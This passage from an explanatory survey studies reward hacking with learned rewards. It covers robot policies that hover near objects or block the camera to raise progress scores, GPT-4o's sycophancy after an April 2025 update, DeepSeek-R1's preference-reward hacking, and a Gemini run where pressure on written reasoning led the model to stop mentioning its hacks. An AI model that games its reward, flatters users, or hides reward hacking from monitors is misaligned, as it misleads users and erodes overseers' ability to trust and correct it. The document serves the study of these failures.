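For some tasks, a program can check the steps directly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a policy build its solution from operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks each step against those types. For example, if an operation should return a list of dates, a step that returns a sentence fails. This check needs no step labels, and fluent wording can't influence it. But a step can have the right type and still contribute nothing to the solution, so rewarding each step that passes could again encourage padding.

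## Experiments on progress models for robots

No program can check the result when a robot folds a shirt, so many developers instead train a vision-language model to estimate from camera images how much of the task the robot has finished. Researchers test these estimates on tasks where a simulator or a person can also check whether the robot succeeded.

### Elapsed time as a label

A vision-language model writes text, so developers can train it to write a task's progress as a percentage. They show it a task description and some video frames, and adjust the network until its number matches a label. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. At each moment, the model receives the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, followed by a progress score. In training,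 the model first learns to imitate worked examples, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for scores close to the label.

For videos of real robots, each frame's label is the share of the recording that has elapsed, or (t − 1)/(T − 1) for frame t of T. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to pick up a plug, 30 seconds to line it up with a socket and 10 seconds to push it in. The frame at 50 seconds, with the plug right in front of the socket, gets the label 83%. If another operator lines up the plug in 5 seconds and takes the same time for the other steps, a nearly identical frame gets 25/35, or 71%.

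Operator mistakes cause larger labelling errors. If an operator drops the plug 40 seconds into a 100-second run, a plug lying on the table is labelled 0% at the start and 40% after the drop. But if such runs are left out of the data, the model is never trained on a plug that missed the socket. When a robot lets go of the plug beside the socket, the image looks much like the one labelled 83%, and the model has had no training example for scoring it lower.

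For *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people mark the end of each stage and gave every stage an equal share of the progress. Having the plug in front of the socket then counts as 67% progress in both runs. Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time.

Schroeder and colleagues also played parts of the real videos backwards and lowered the progress labels to match. This teaches the model that progress can fall, but the reversed videos only show robots retracing successful paths. A reversed insertion, for example, shows the gripper pulling the plug straight out, not fumbling it. They had better labels for simulated videos, because the simulator provides the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. They also inserted random actions into the simulated demonstrations to produce genuine failures and recoveries.

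### Learning with the score as the only reward

Schroeder and colleagues then used their model, SOLE-R1, to train policies on 40 tasks in four simulated test suites and on a real robot arm. The tasks included opening a drawer, turning a stove knob and picking up a can. Each policy started with random actions and had no demonstrations and no signal of success. Its only reward was SOLE-R1's score, scaled and clipped.

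Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the scorer, on 7 with GPT-5, and on 5 with Gemini. Specialised robot reward models that give a score without written reasoning achieved almost nothing outside one of the simulated suites. SOLE-R1 also worked with some robots and camera angles not in its training data.

Each simulated result is an average of three training runs, while each real-robot result comes from a single run. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the main Gemini model in the test, date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how well the general-purpose models of late 2026 would do.

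### Perceived and true success

For each task, Schroeder and colleagues plotted the policy's *perceived success*, based on the highest progress score it obtained, against its *true success*, based on the highest true reward. The plots distinguish two kinds of failure. A policy with high perceived success and low true success has hacked its reward. If both are low, the progress score was too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

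A designer without a true measure of success can still notice the second kind of failure, because the score stays low. Reward hacking produces a high score, so it goes unnoticed until someone watches the robot.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 runs by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause. Runs scored by GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly through reward hacking, while those scored by SOLE-R1 failed mostly because of weak signals. The table gives the share of failures from each cause for three of the scorers.

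| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell the object's state from the images | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on an appearance typical of success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 runs were divided among all the methods, so each percentage is based on few runs. But the difference in the fourth row is large and agrees with the plot. A general-purpose model might mistake a gripper in front of an object for one holding it. The policy then learned to put the gripper in front of the object.

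The researchers retrained SOLE-R1 with parts of its training removed to find out which parts made it resistant to reward hacking. Without the simulated failures, it learned only from expert videos and their reversed clips, and reward hacking increased substantially. Policies learned to raise the score by hovering near an object, lining it up with its target or blocking the camera's view of a failure. Removing the general training in spatial reasoning also increased hacking. Removing the written explanations instead made the scores flatter and noisier, so more policies failed to learn anything.

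### Robots that stop at good enough

Tan and colleagues used a progress score differently, as the potential Φ in potential-based shaping. Their model compares images from before and after a movement and estimates what fraction of the remaining distance the robot covered. A change from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, because it covers half of what was left. A backward movement counts as a fraction of the progress already made. The accumulated total therefore always stays between 0 and 1.

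On three real-robot tasks, policies trained with the full method succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without potential-based shaping, the success rate was 41.3%, and the robots reached states that earned a high score and stayed there.

Plain differences in Φ can produce this behaviour because, as shown earlier, they reward a policy for remaining where the score is high. Suppose a robot holds the plug in front of the socket at a score of 0.9. Pushing it in succeeds with probability q and ends the run at a score of 1. Otherwise the plug falls out of reach, and the score drops to 0.2 and stays there. With plain differences alone, the reward is 0.1 for success, −0.7 for failure and 0 for holding still, so the robot should push only if q is above 87.5%. Adding a reward of 1 for success lowers this threshold to 39%.

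Potential-based shaping subtracts a total of 0.9 whether the robot holds still forever, drops the plug, or succeeds. If it holds still, the subtraction is spread over many small steps. Only success also earns the reward of 1, so the robot should push however small q is, just as it should without shaping.

SOLE-R1 rewards the progress score itself at every step, which creates the same incentive as rewarding plain differences in the score. If runs never end, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Schroeder and colleagues tried potential-based shaping and found the plain score sufficient, but they had no separate success reward, and shaping can't supply one.

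The comparison between 85.0% and 41.3% is the clearest evidence in *Robo-Dopamine* that shaping helps. In simulation, the full method ended at 81.0%, barely above the 79.9% for a reward given only at success, although it got most of the way to that level in 395 attempts instead of 560. On eight real tasks, it reached 95.2% compared with 68.0%, but the two methods also used different learning algorithms.

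### A learned judge of success

In *Robo-Dopamine*, the reward before shaping is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. So that nobody has to watch every attempt, the program counts a task as complete when the learned score Φ reaches 0.95. The full reward is therefore

[1 if Φ(next) ≥ 0.95, otherwise 0] + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

The invariance theorem covers only the last two terms, and the first term depends on the same learned score. If a plug lying across the socket scores 0.96, the best policy may be to lay it there, and shaping will preserve that policy. This is an inference from the paper's equations. Tan and colleagues say the method leaves the task's objective unchanged, but that is true only if a score of 0.95 always means success.

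Their model classifies recorded attempts fairly accurately. They collected 180 attempts, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures, and the larger version of the model classified 92.8% of them correctly using several cameras. A policy trained on the model's score could learn to reach the kinds of state that led the model to misclassify the other 7.2%. The trained robots' high success rates suggest that they seldom reached such states within about 150 attempts. More training would give them more chances to do so, as it did in the earlier experiment on incomplete programming tests.

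The proof also doesn't cover attempts that end, as a robot's do. Tan and colleagues let the number of steps, T, grow without limit, which removes the γᵀΦ(last state) that the shaping terms otherwise leave in the total. When an attempt ends, the program can remove this term by counting Φ as zero in the last state, as explained earlier. If the attempt merely ran out of time, the critic can instead estimate what would have followed had it continued.

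Suppose the program does neither, and the robot with the plug has one move left. At γ = 0.99, holding still earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009. A successful push earns 1 + 0.99 − 0.9 = 1.09, and a failed one earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.70. Pushing has the higher expected reward only if q is above 39%, the same threshold as for plain differences with a success reward. After a success, the leftover term does little harm because it is between 0.95γ and γ. After a timeout, it rewards the robot for stopping close to the goal. This too is an inference from the equations, and the code may well treat the last state correctly.

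### False successes and missed successes

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy with a vision-language model as the only measure of success. The model classifies each attempt as a success or failure instead of giving a percentage. In one task, a simulated arm had to fit a nut over a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task in any of five training runs. The model often classified an attempt as successful as soon as the arm picked up the nut.

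Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's network alone and rewrites its instructions before training starts. A second vision-language model sees examples of the judge's errors on a few successful demonstrations and proposes a new description of the task. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

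It repeats this for 100 rounds. Because of the small weight, one percentage point of false successes counts as much as a hundred percentage points of missed ones. On a task of moving a can to a bin, the best wording changed the judge's answers as follows.

| | Original wording | Optimised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished clips judged as success | 26.1% | 0% |
| Finished clips judged as success | 100% | 68.8% |

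The new wording can improve training even though it misses almost a third of the successes. Suppose the policy can lift the can every time but puts it in the bin only 60% of the time, and the original judge accepts lifting as success. Lifting then earns an average of 1 and placing earns 0.6, so training favours lifting. With the new wording, lifting earns 0 and placing earns 0.6 × 0.688, or 0.41, so training favours placing, although the missed successes weaken its reward.

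In simulation, the new wording raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy's success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original wording, and about the same as with the true reward. Some of the instructions that worked best were factually wrong. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model misidentified the stick as red when the gripper was next to it.

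The 0% false-success rate comes from clips of three successful demonstrations, cut off at different points. The clips show unfinished attempts but no failed ones, such as a can dropped beside the bin. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the wording could also overfit to the conditions in those few videos.

### Gates and consistency checks

A program can also withhold the reward when the score looks unreliable, instead of correcting the score in advance. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single successful demonstration as a reference. A small network compares the robot's last five frames with every stretch of the reference and finds the best match. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and lies further along the reference than any match already rewarded. Otherwise it receives nothing. The policy therefore gets no reward for reaching a state unlike anything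 in the reference or for returning to an earlier stage.

To isolate the effect of this gate, Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding clothes. They converted the scores of several models to rewards by the same rule, giving 1 for each new highest score. With the gate, the failed attempt earned 0.50 times as much as the successful one. For four rival models, the ratio was between 0.82 and 0.97. Without the gate, the failed attempt earned about 1.89 times as much as the successful one. The gate clearly matters in this example, but the comparison covers only one pair of attempts.

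They also used the score to improve an existing policy on a real two-armed robot. The table shows how many of 30 test attempts succeeded after 90 training attempts. RoboMeter is an earlier progress model.

| Task | Before training | Reward for success only | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
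| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

A progress score helps with folding clothes because the robot almost never completes a fold by chance and so learns little from a success reward. Progress scores can also hurt training, as in the handover task, where training on RoboMeter's scores produced a much worse policy than rewarding success alone. In RARM's simulated tests, all methods also received the true success signal, so those tests don't show how well the gated score works by itself.

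Tan and colleagues propose a different check. Their model can estimate progress forward from the starting images or backward from images of the goal. The two estimates tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones. The program therefore multiplies each update to the score by a weight of

exp(−α × (difference / average)²)

where α sets how strict the check is. With α = 5, estimates of 0.85 and 0.75 get a weight of 0.92, and estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 get a weight of less than 0.01. Both estimates come from the same network, however, so they can agree on the same mistake, like reward models in an ensemble that share their pretraining. The check was optional, and the ablation study doesn't isolate its effect.

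Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, also reward only new highest scores. They found that a single falsely high score can then prevent the robot from being rewarded for later progress. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot gets a large reward at the third step and nothing for real progress until the score passes 0.9. Their program compares each score with the median of its neighbours and discards isolated peaks, including the 0.9 here. This works for random errors, which seldom last. But a policy that has learned to produce a false 0.9 can hold it for ten steps, and the median will then also be 0.9.

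Yong and colleagues limited this risk mainly by using the score as a reward for only the first 200,000 of about 50 million training steps. These early rewards were meant to give the critic reasonable starting values. After that, the policy trained on the true success signal and a bonus for confident choices of action, so it could no longer gain reward by exploiting the score. The method requires a true success signal, but when one is available, it is a simple way to get some of the benefit of a learned score. Success rates were up to 5% higher than with earlier fine-tuning methods on familiar tasks and up to 10% higher on unfamiliar ones, although the confidence bonus accounts for much of this improvement.

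A gate or filter is also part of the reward, so the policy can learn to satisfy it. RARM's threshold blocks states that look unfamiliar, but a failure that looks just like the reference video will pass. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that camera images may not show whether a grasp is stable or a contact is firm.

### Labels from real failures

SOLE-R1 learned about failure from random actions in a simulator, but a real policy fails in less random ways. *ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets labels for such failures from human interventions. When a robot policy gets into trouble, a human operator often takes over and repairs the damage. Progress had stopped or reversed before the takeover and resumed after it, so the moment of takeover provides labels without anyone having to label individual frames.

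The takeover doesn't show how much progress the robot lost, since the robot may have stalled, wandered off or undone its own work. Gu and colleagues therefore train the model to score changes before the takeover as negative, without specifying how negative. The recovery gets ordinary time labels. One weakness is that the program treats everything from the start of the current stage up to the takeover as failure. If the robot approached a glass correctly for ten seconds and then knocked it over, the correct approach also gets a negative label.

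On a recording of a robot making a whiskey sour, the model's score turned negative each time the robot failed to scoop up ice, while an earlier model, STEAM, missed the failures. Gu and colleagues then trained policies to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to actions that raised the score and to stages where robots often failed. (The robotics company Physical Intelligence also uses a learned value function to decide which recorded actions to favour.) Across six tasks, average success was 11.6% higher than with STEAM. The robot cleared a table in 90.0% of attempts and made the drink in 76.7%, compared with 6.7% and 0% for plain imitation. The weighting by stage contributed to these results, so they don't measure the effect of the failure labels alone.

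In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pay people to label failures. Annotators mark only where each stage ends and which stretches of video show clumsy work or a setback, and a program turns these marks into a progress curve. Suppose a robot assembling a model aeroplane has completed six of nine stages and drops the screw halfway through the seventh. A progress measure based on elapsed time would keep rising. This curve falls from 6.5/9 to 6/9, so the robot loses only its credit for the unfinished seventh stage. Annotation took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 when people had to give numerical scores. Reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without changes, compared with 76% of the numerical ones.

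### Offline accuracy and results in training

Training a policy on every candidate score takes a lot of time and compute, so developers usually test the scores on recordings first. The most common test measures the rank correlation between the scores and the time order of frames in successful demonstrations. A correlation of 1 means every later frame scored higher than every earlier one. Tan and colleagues' best model averaged about 0.95.

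As noted at the start, a clock would get a perfect result on this test. The correlation also hides large errors in individual frames. Suppose a model ranks 100 frames correctly, except that it gives the tenth frame the highest score of all. The rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n³ − n)

where d is a frame's error in rank and n is the number of frames. The tenth frame is 90 places too high, and each of the 90 frames after it is one place too low. The sum is 90² + 90 = 8,190, and the correlation is still 0.95. A policy trained on this score would have good reason to go to the state in the tenth frame and stay there.

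Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If a near-miss scores 0.97 and a success scores 1.00, the order is right, but a threshold of 0.95 accepts both. Successful demonstrations also leave out most of the states that a policy could exploit, such as an arm blocking the camera. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests should include failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries. They add that even an accurate score may be too noisy to use for training, or too slow to compute.

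The experiments support this caution. GPT-5 classified 84% of Tan and colleagues' 180 recorded attempts correctly, yet policies trained on its scores in the SOLE-R1 experiments often learned to get high scores without completing the task. GVL prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress. On recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, Tan and colleagues measured rank correlations of about 0.4 for GVL and between 0.85 and 0.95 for their own models. When Yang and colleagues trained policies on long LIBERO tasks, success was 45% with GVL and 37% with Tan and colleagues' *Robo-Dopamine* model. The much higher rank correlation brought no visible advantage in training, although the difference in success could be due to chance and the two papers used different set-ups.

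*Grana* provides some contrary evidence. Cao and colleagues constructed progress curves for 50 unfamiliar tasks and measured how far four reward models' scores were from them. On the two tasks where they trained policies, the models with lower errors produced policies with equal or higher success. The curves include failed attempts and recoveries, so this test is more demanding than ordering the frames of successful videos. The policies also learned from fixed recordings, so they couldn't explore new states where the score was too high.

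## Reports from the training of released systems

Developers of released systems often train on several rewards at once, and their policies are much larger than those in the step-score experiments. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters. Few outsiders can afford to repeat such a training run, so most of the evidence comes from the developers' own documents.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

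On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become *sycophantic*. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned these votes into a reward, but a learned model presumably predicted them, since nobody has voted on the responses that a model writes during training. The update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data.

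OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, the main signal might score a candid response at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while two new signals each score the candid response at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

| Weights | Candid response | Flattering response |
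|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 0.6, two new signals 0.2 each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid response ahead, but adding both puts it behind. Testing each change separately would miss this. With just three changes, a developer would need eight training runs to test every combination.

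The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no measurements to support it, such as figures for sycophancy before and after the update or results from a model trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the change. It had seen cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

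### Why the tests before release missed it

The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called that decision wrong.

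According to OpenAI, user tests like this one look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had added the same votes to the reward, which weakened the test in a way the post doesn't state explicitly. If people tend to approve of flattery, a reward fitted to their votes will encourage it, and a test that counts their votes will record an improvement. The gold-model experiments avoid this problem by judging the policy on a score it never trains on.

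In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people grow tired of flattery, but otherwise long-term satisfaction will have the same flaw as the votes. OpenAI later decided to measure sycophancy directly and to let behaviour problems block a release, which seems a more reliable fix.

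### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version of the model, R1-Zero, whose reward came entirely from fixed rules. A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones, ran code against test cases, and checked that each response had the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

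*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the three reasons DeepSeek's original report gave for abandoning process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a learned step score "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. The current version of DeepSeek's report makes a milder claim, that learned reward models of any kind are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and adds that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

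These are the developer's explanations, and the paper contains no comparison between R1-Zero and a similar model trained with step scores. "Inevitably" is also stronger than the controlled experiments support, since some of them got better results by combining step scores with an answer check. But the policies in those experiments could collapse after a few hundred training steps, and DeepSeek trained for thousands. R1-Zero's results show that DeepSeek didn't need step scores to make large gains on problems with checkable answers, but not that step scores would have made the model worse.

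### A limit on the preference reward

Rules can't check whether an essay is well written, so DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests in R1 itself. To train the one for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of responses four times each, with the responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

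Even with these precautions, the preference reward rose during training while performance on programming problems from the website Codeforces fell. Guo and colleagues plot both curves and attribute the fall to reward hacking. They therefore used this reward for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

The plot is a real measurement, but something other than reward hacking could explain it. The policy may have become more helpful on general requests while losing some of its ability to program. The 66,000 pairs contained no reasoning questions, so the helpfulness score was not meant to track programming skill. To tell which explanation is right, DeepSeek would have needed people to rate the general responses throughout the run.

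The table compares the model before and after the final round of 1,700 steps.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests judged by a language model | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, also judged by a language model | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1% | 79.8% |

Programming improved, so the released model shows no sign of the fall in the plot. That fits DeepSeek's decision to stop early, though this round also used rule-based rewards, which may have offset some damage. The large gains in the first two rows are harder to interpret, because a language model judged both the pairs used to train the reward and the answers on the tests. DeepSeek also used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect those pairs. Human votes on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena give some independent support. A week after its release, R1 shared first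 place there in a version of the ranking that adjusts for style.

DeepSeek also used a learned judge in a less risky way. Between the two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several solutions per problem, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were judged correct as examples for it to imitate. For some problems, DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, comparing each solution with a reference answer. It could still accept a wrong solution, but DeepSeek wasn't updating the model after each verdict, so the model had no chance to learn which mistakes the judge accepts.

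### Learning from labelled robot actions

The robotics company Physical Intelligence builds a similar separation into its main training method. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, train a policy that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and a written instruction. The method repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
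2. A value function learns from all the recordings to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a very low value.
3. The value function labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative", and the policy learns to imitate the actions together with their labels.

For the labels, the program compares the robot's progress over 50 steps, or one second, with what the value function predicted:

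advantage = value 50 steps later − value now − 50

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, so the value is −400. If it predicts 330 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −330 + 400 − 50 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it predicts 370, the advantage is −20. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data count as positive, and they label all the operator's corrections positive.

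The policy also learns from the bad actions, as examples of the label "negative". When the robot works on its own, the program always sets the label to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in the recordings.

### How labels differ from a score to climb

Suppose the value function wrongly rates a task as almost finished when the gripper is only hovering beside a coffee cup. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make hovering more likely with every update, and a larger error would change the policy more. With labels, training makes hovering more likely only if it occurs in the recordings, and overrating it by 1,000 steps has no more effect than overrating it just enough to cross the threshold.

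Bayes' rule gives a limit on the effect. If 40% of the recorded actions in some situation are positive, a policy that has learned the recordings exactly satisfies

P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) / 0.4 ≤ 2.5 × P(action)

A wrong label can therefore make an action at most 2.5 times as likely as it was in the recordings. The KL divergence for that choice is at most ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If only 10% of the actions are positive, as in one of the laundry tasks, the limit is a factor of 10. These limits apply to one choice of action in one round. Small changes in each choice can still add up over a long task, as the theorems on KL penalties showed.

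New recordings then help correct the mistake. When a robot hovers until time runs out, a person labels the attempt a failure, and the next value function learns from that recording. The value function learns from the actual outcomes of attempts rather than from its own later estimates, so it avoids the build-up of errors that affects bootstrapped critics. In each round, Amin and colleagues retrain both networks from their pretrained versions, which they found useful for preventing drift.

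The developers can also amplify the effect of the "positive" label while the robot is working. They found that strong amplification can push actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and make the movements too aggressive, so they rely mainly on the threshold and amplify the label's effect only moderately.

### Results for π\*0.6

People judged whether each test attempt succeeded, so the results don't depend on the value function. For folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded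 97% of the time.

When the robot assembled cardboard boxes, its completions per hour dropped after the first round, then rose to about twice the original rate after the second.

The doubling reflects the whole method, because the earlier policy had neither the new recordings nor the new labels. Amin and colleagues didn't report results for plain imitation of the new successful attempts. They did try two other learning methods on the same data for a simpler laundry task. One, PPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions with a higher advantage more likely. The other imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. The policies trained with these methods both completed far fewer tasks per hour than π\*0.6.

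This comparison is good evidence that training with the labels makes better use of recorded data than PPO does, but it provides little evidence about reward hacking. PPO normally needs fresh data after every few updates, and the developers had to tightly limit how much each update changed the policy to keep training stable. PPO hardly improved on the earlier policy, and the paper contains no evidence that it found a way to raise the score without doing the task.

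### Training on written reasoning

Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), covers a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the direct pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the drop. The figures for unmentioned hacks come from one small run that wasn't part of any released model.

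### Missing controls and selective disclosure

Google's comparison run is unusual. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no run that left one of them out. DeepSeek did test one minor reward, the share of words in the intended language, which it had added to stop R1 from mixing languages. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. It kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. A similar pair of runs for the thumbs signal, even on a smaller model, would have tested OpenAI's explanation.

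Published cases are also weak evidence of how often learned rewards fail. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after millions of people could see the result. A developer that discovers a gamed reward before release can fix it without telling anyone, and nobody can report a case that hasn't been discovered.

DeepSeek's plot of the rising reward and falling programming score is ambiguous, but it is a useful example for future reports. Outsiders can learn much more from seeing a learned score and an independent measure tracked through the same training run than from a developer's statement that reward hacking occurred.
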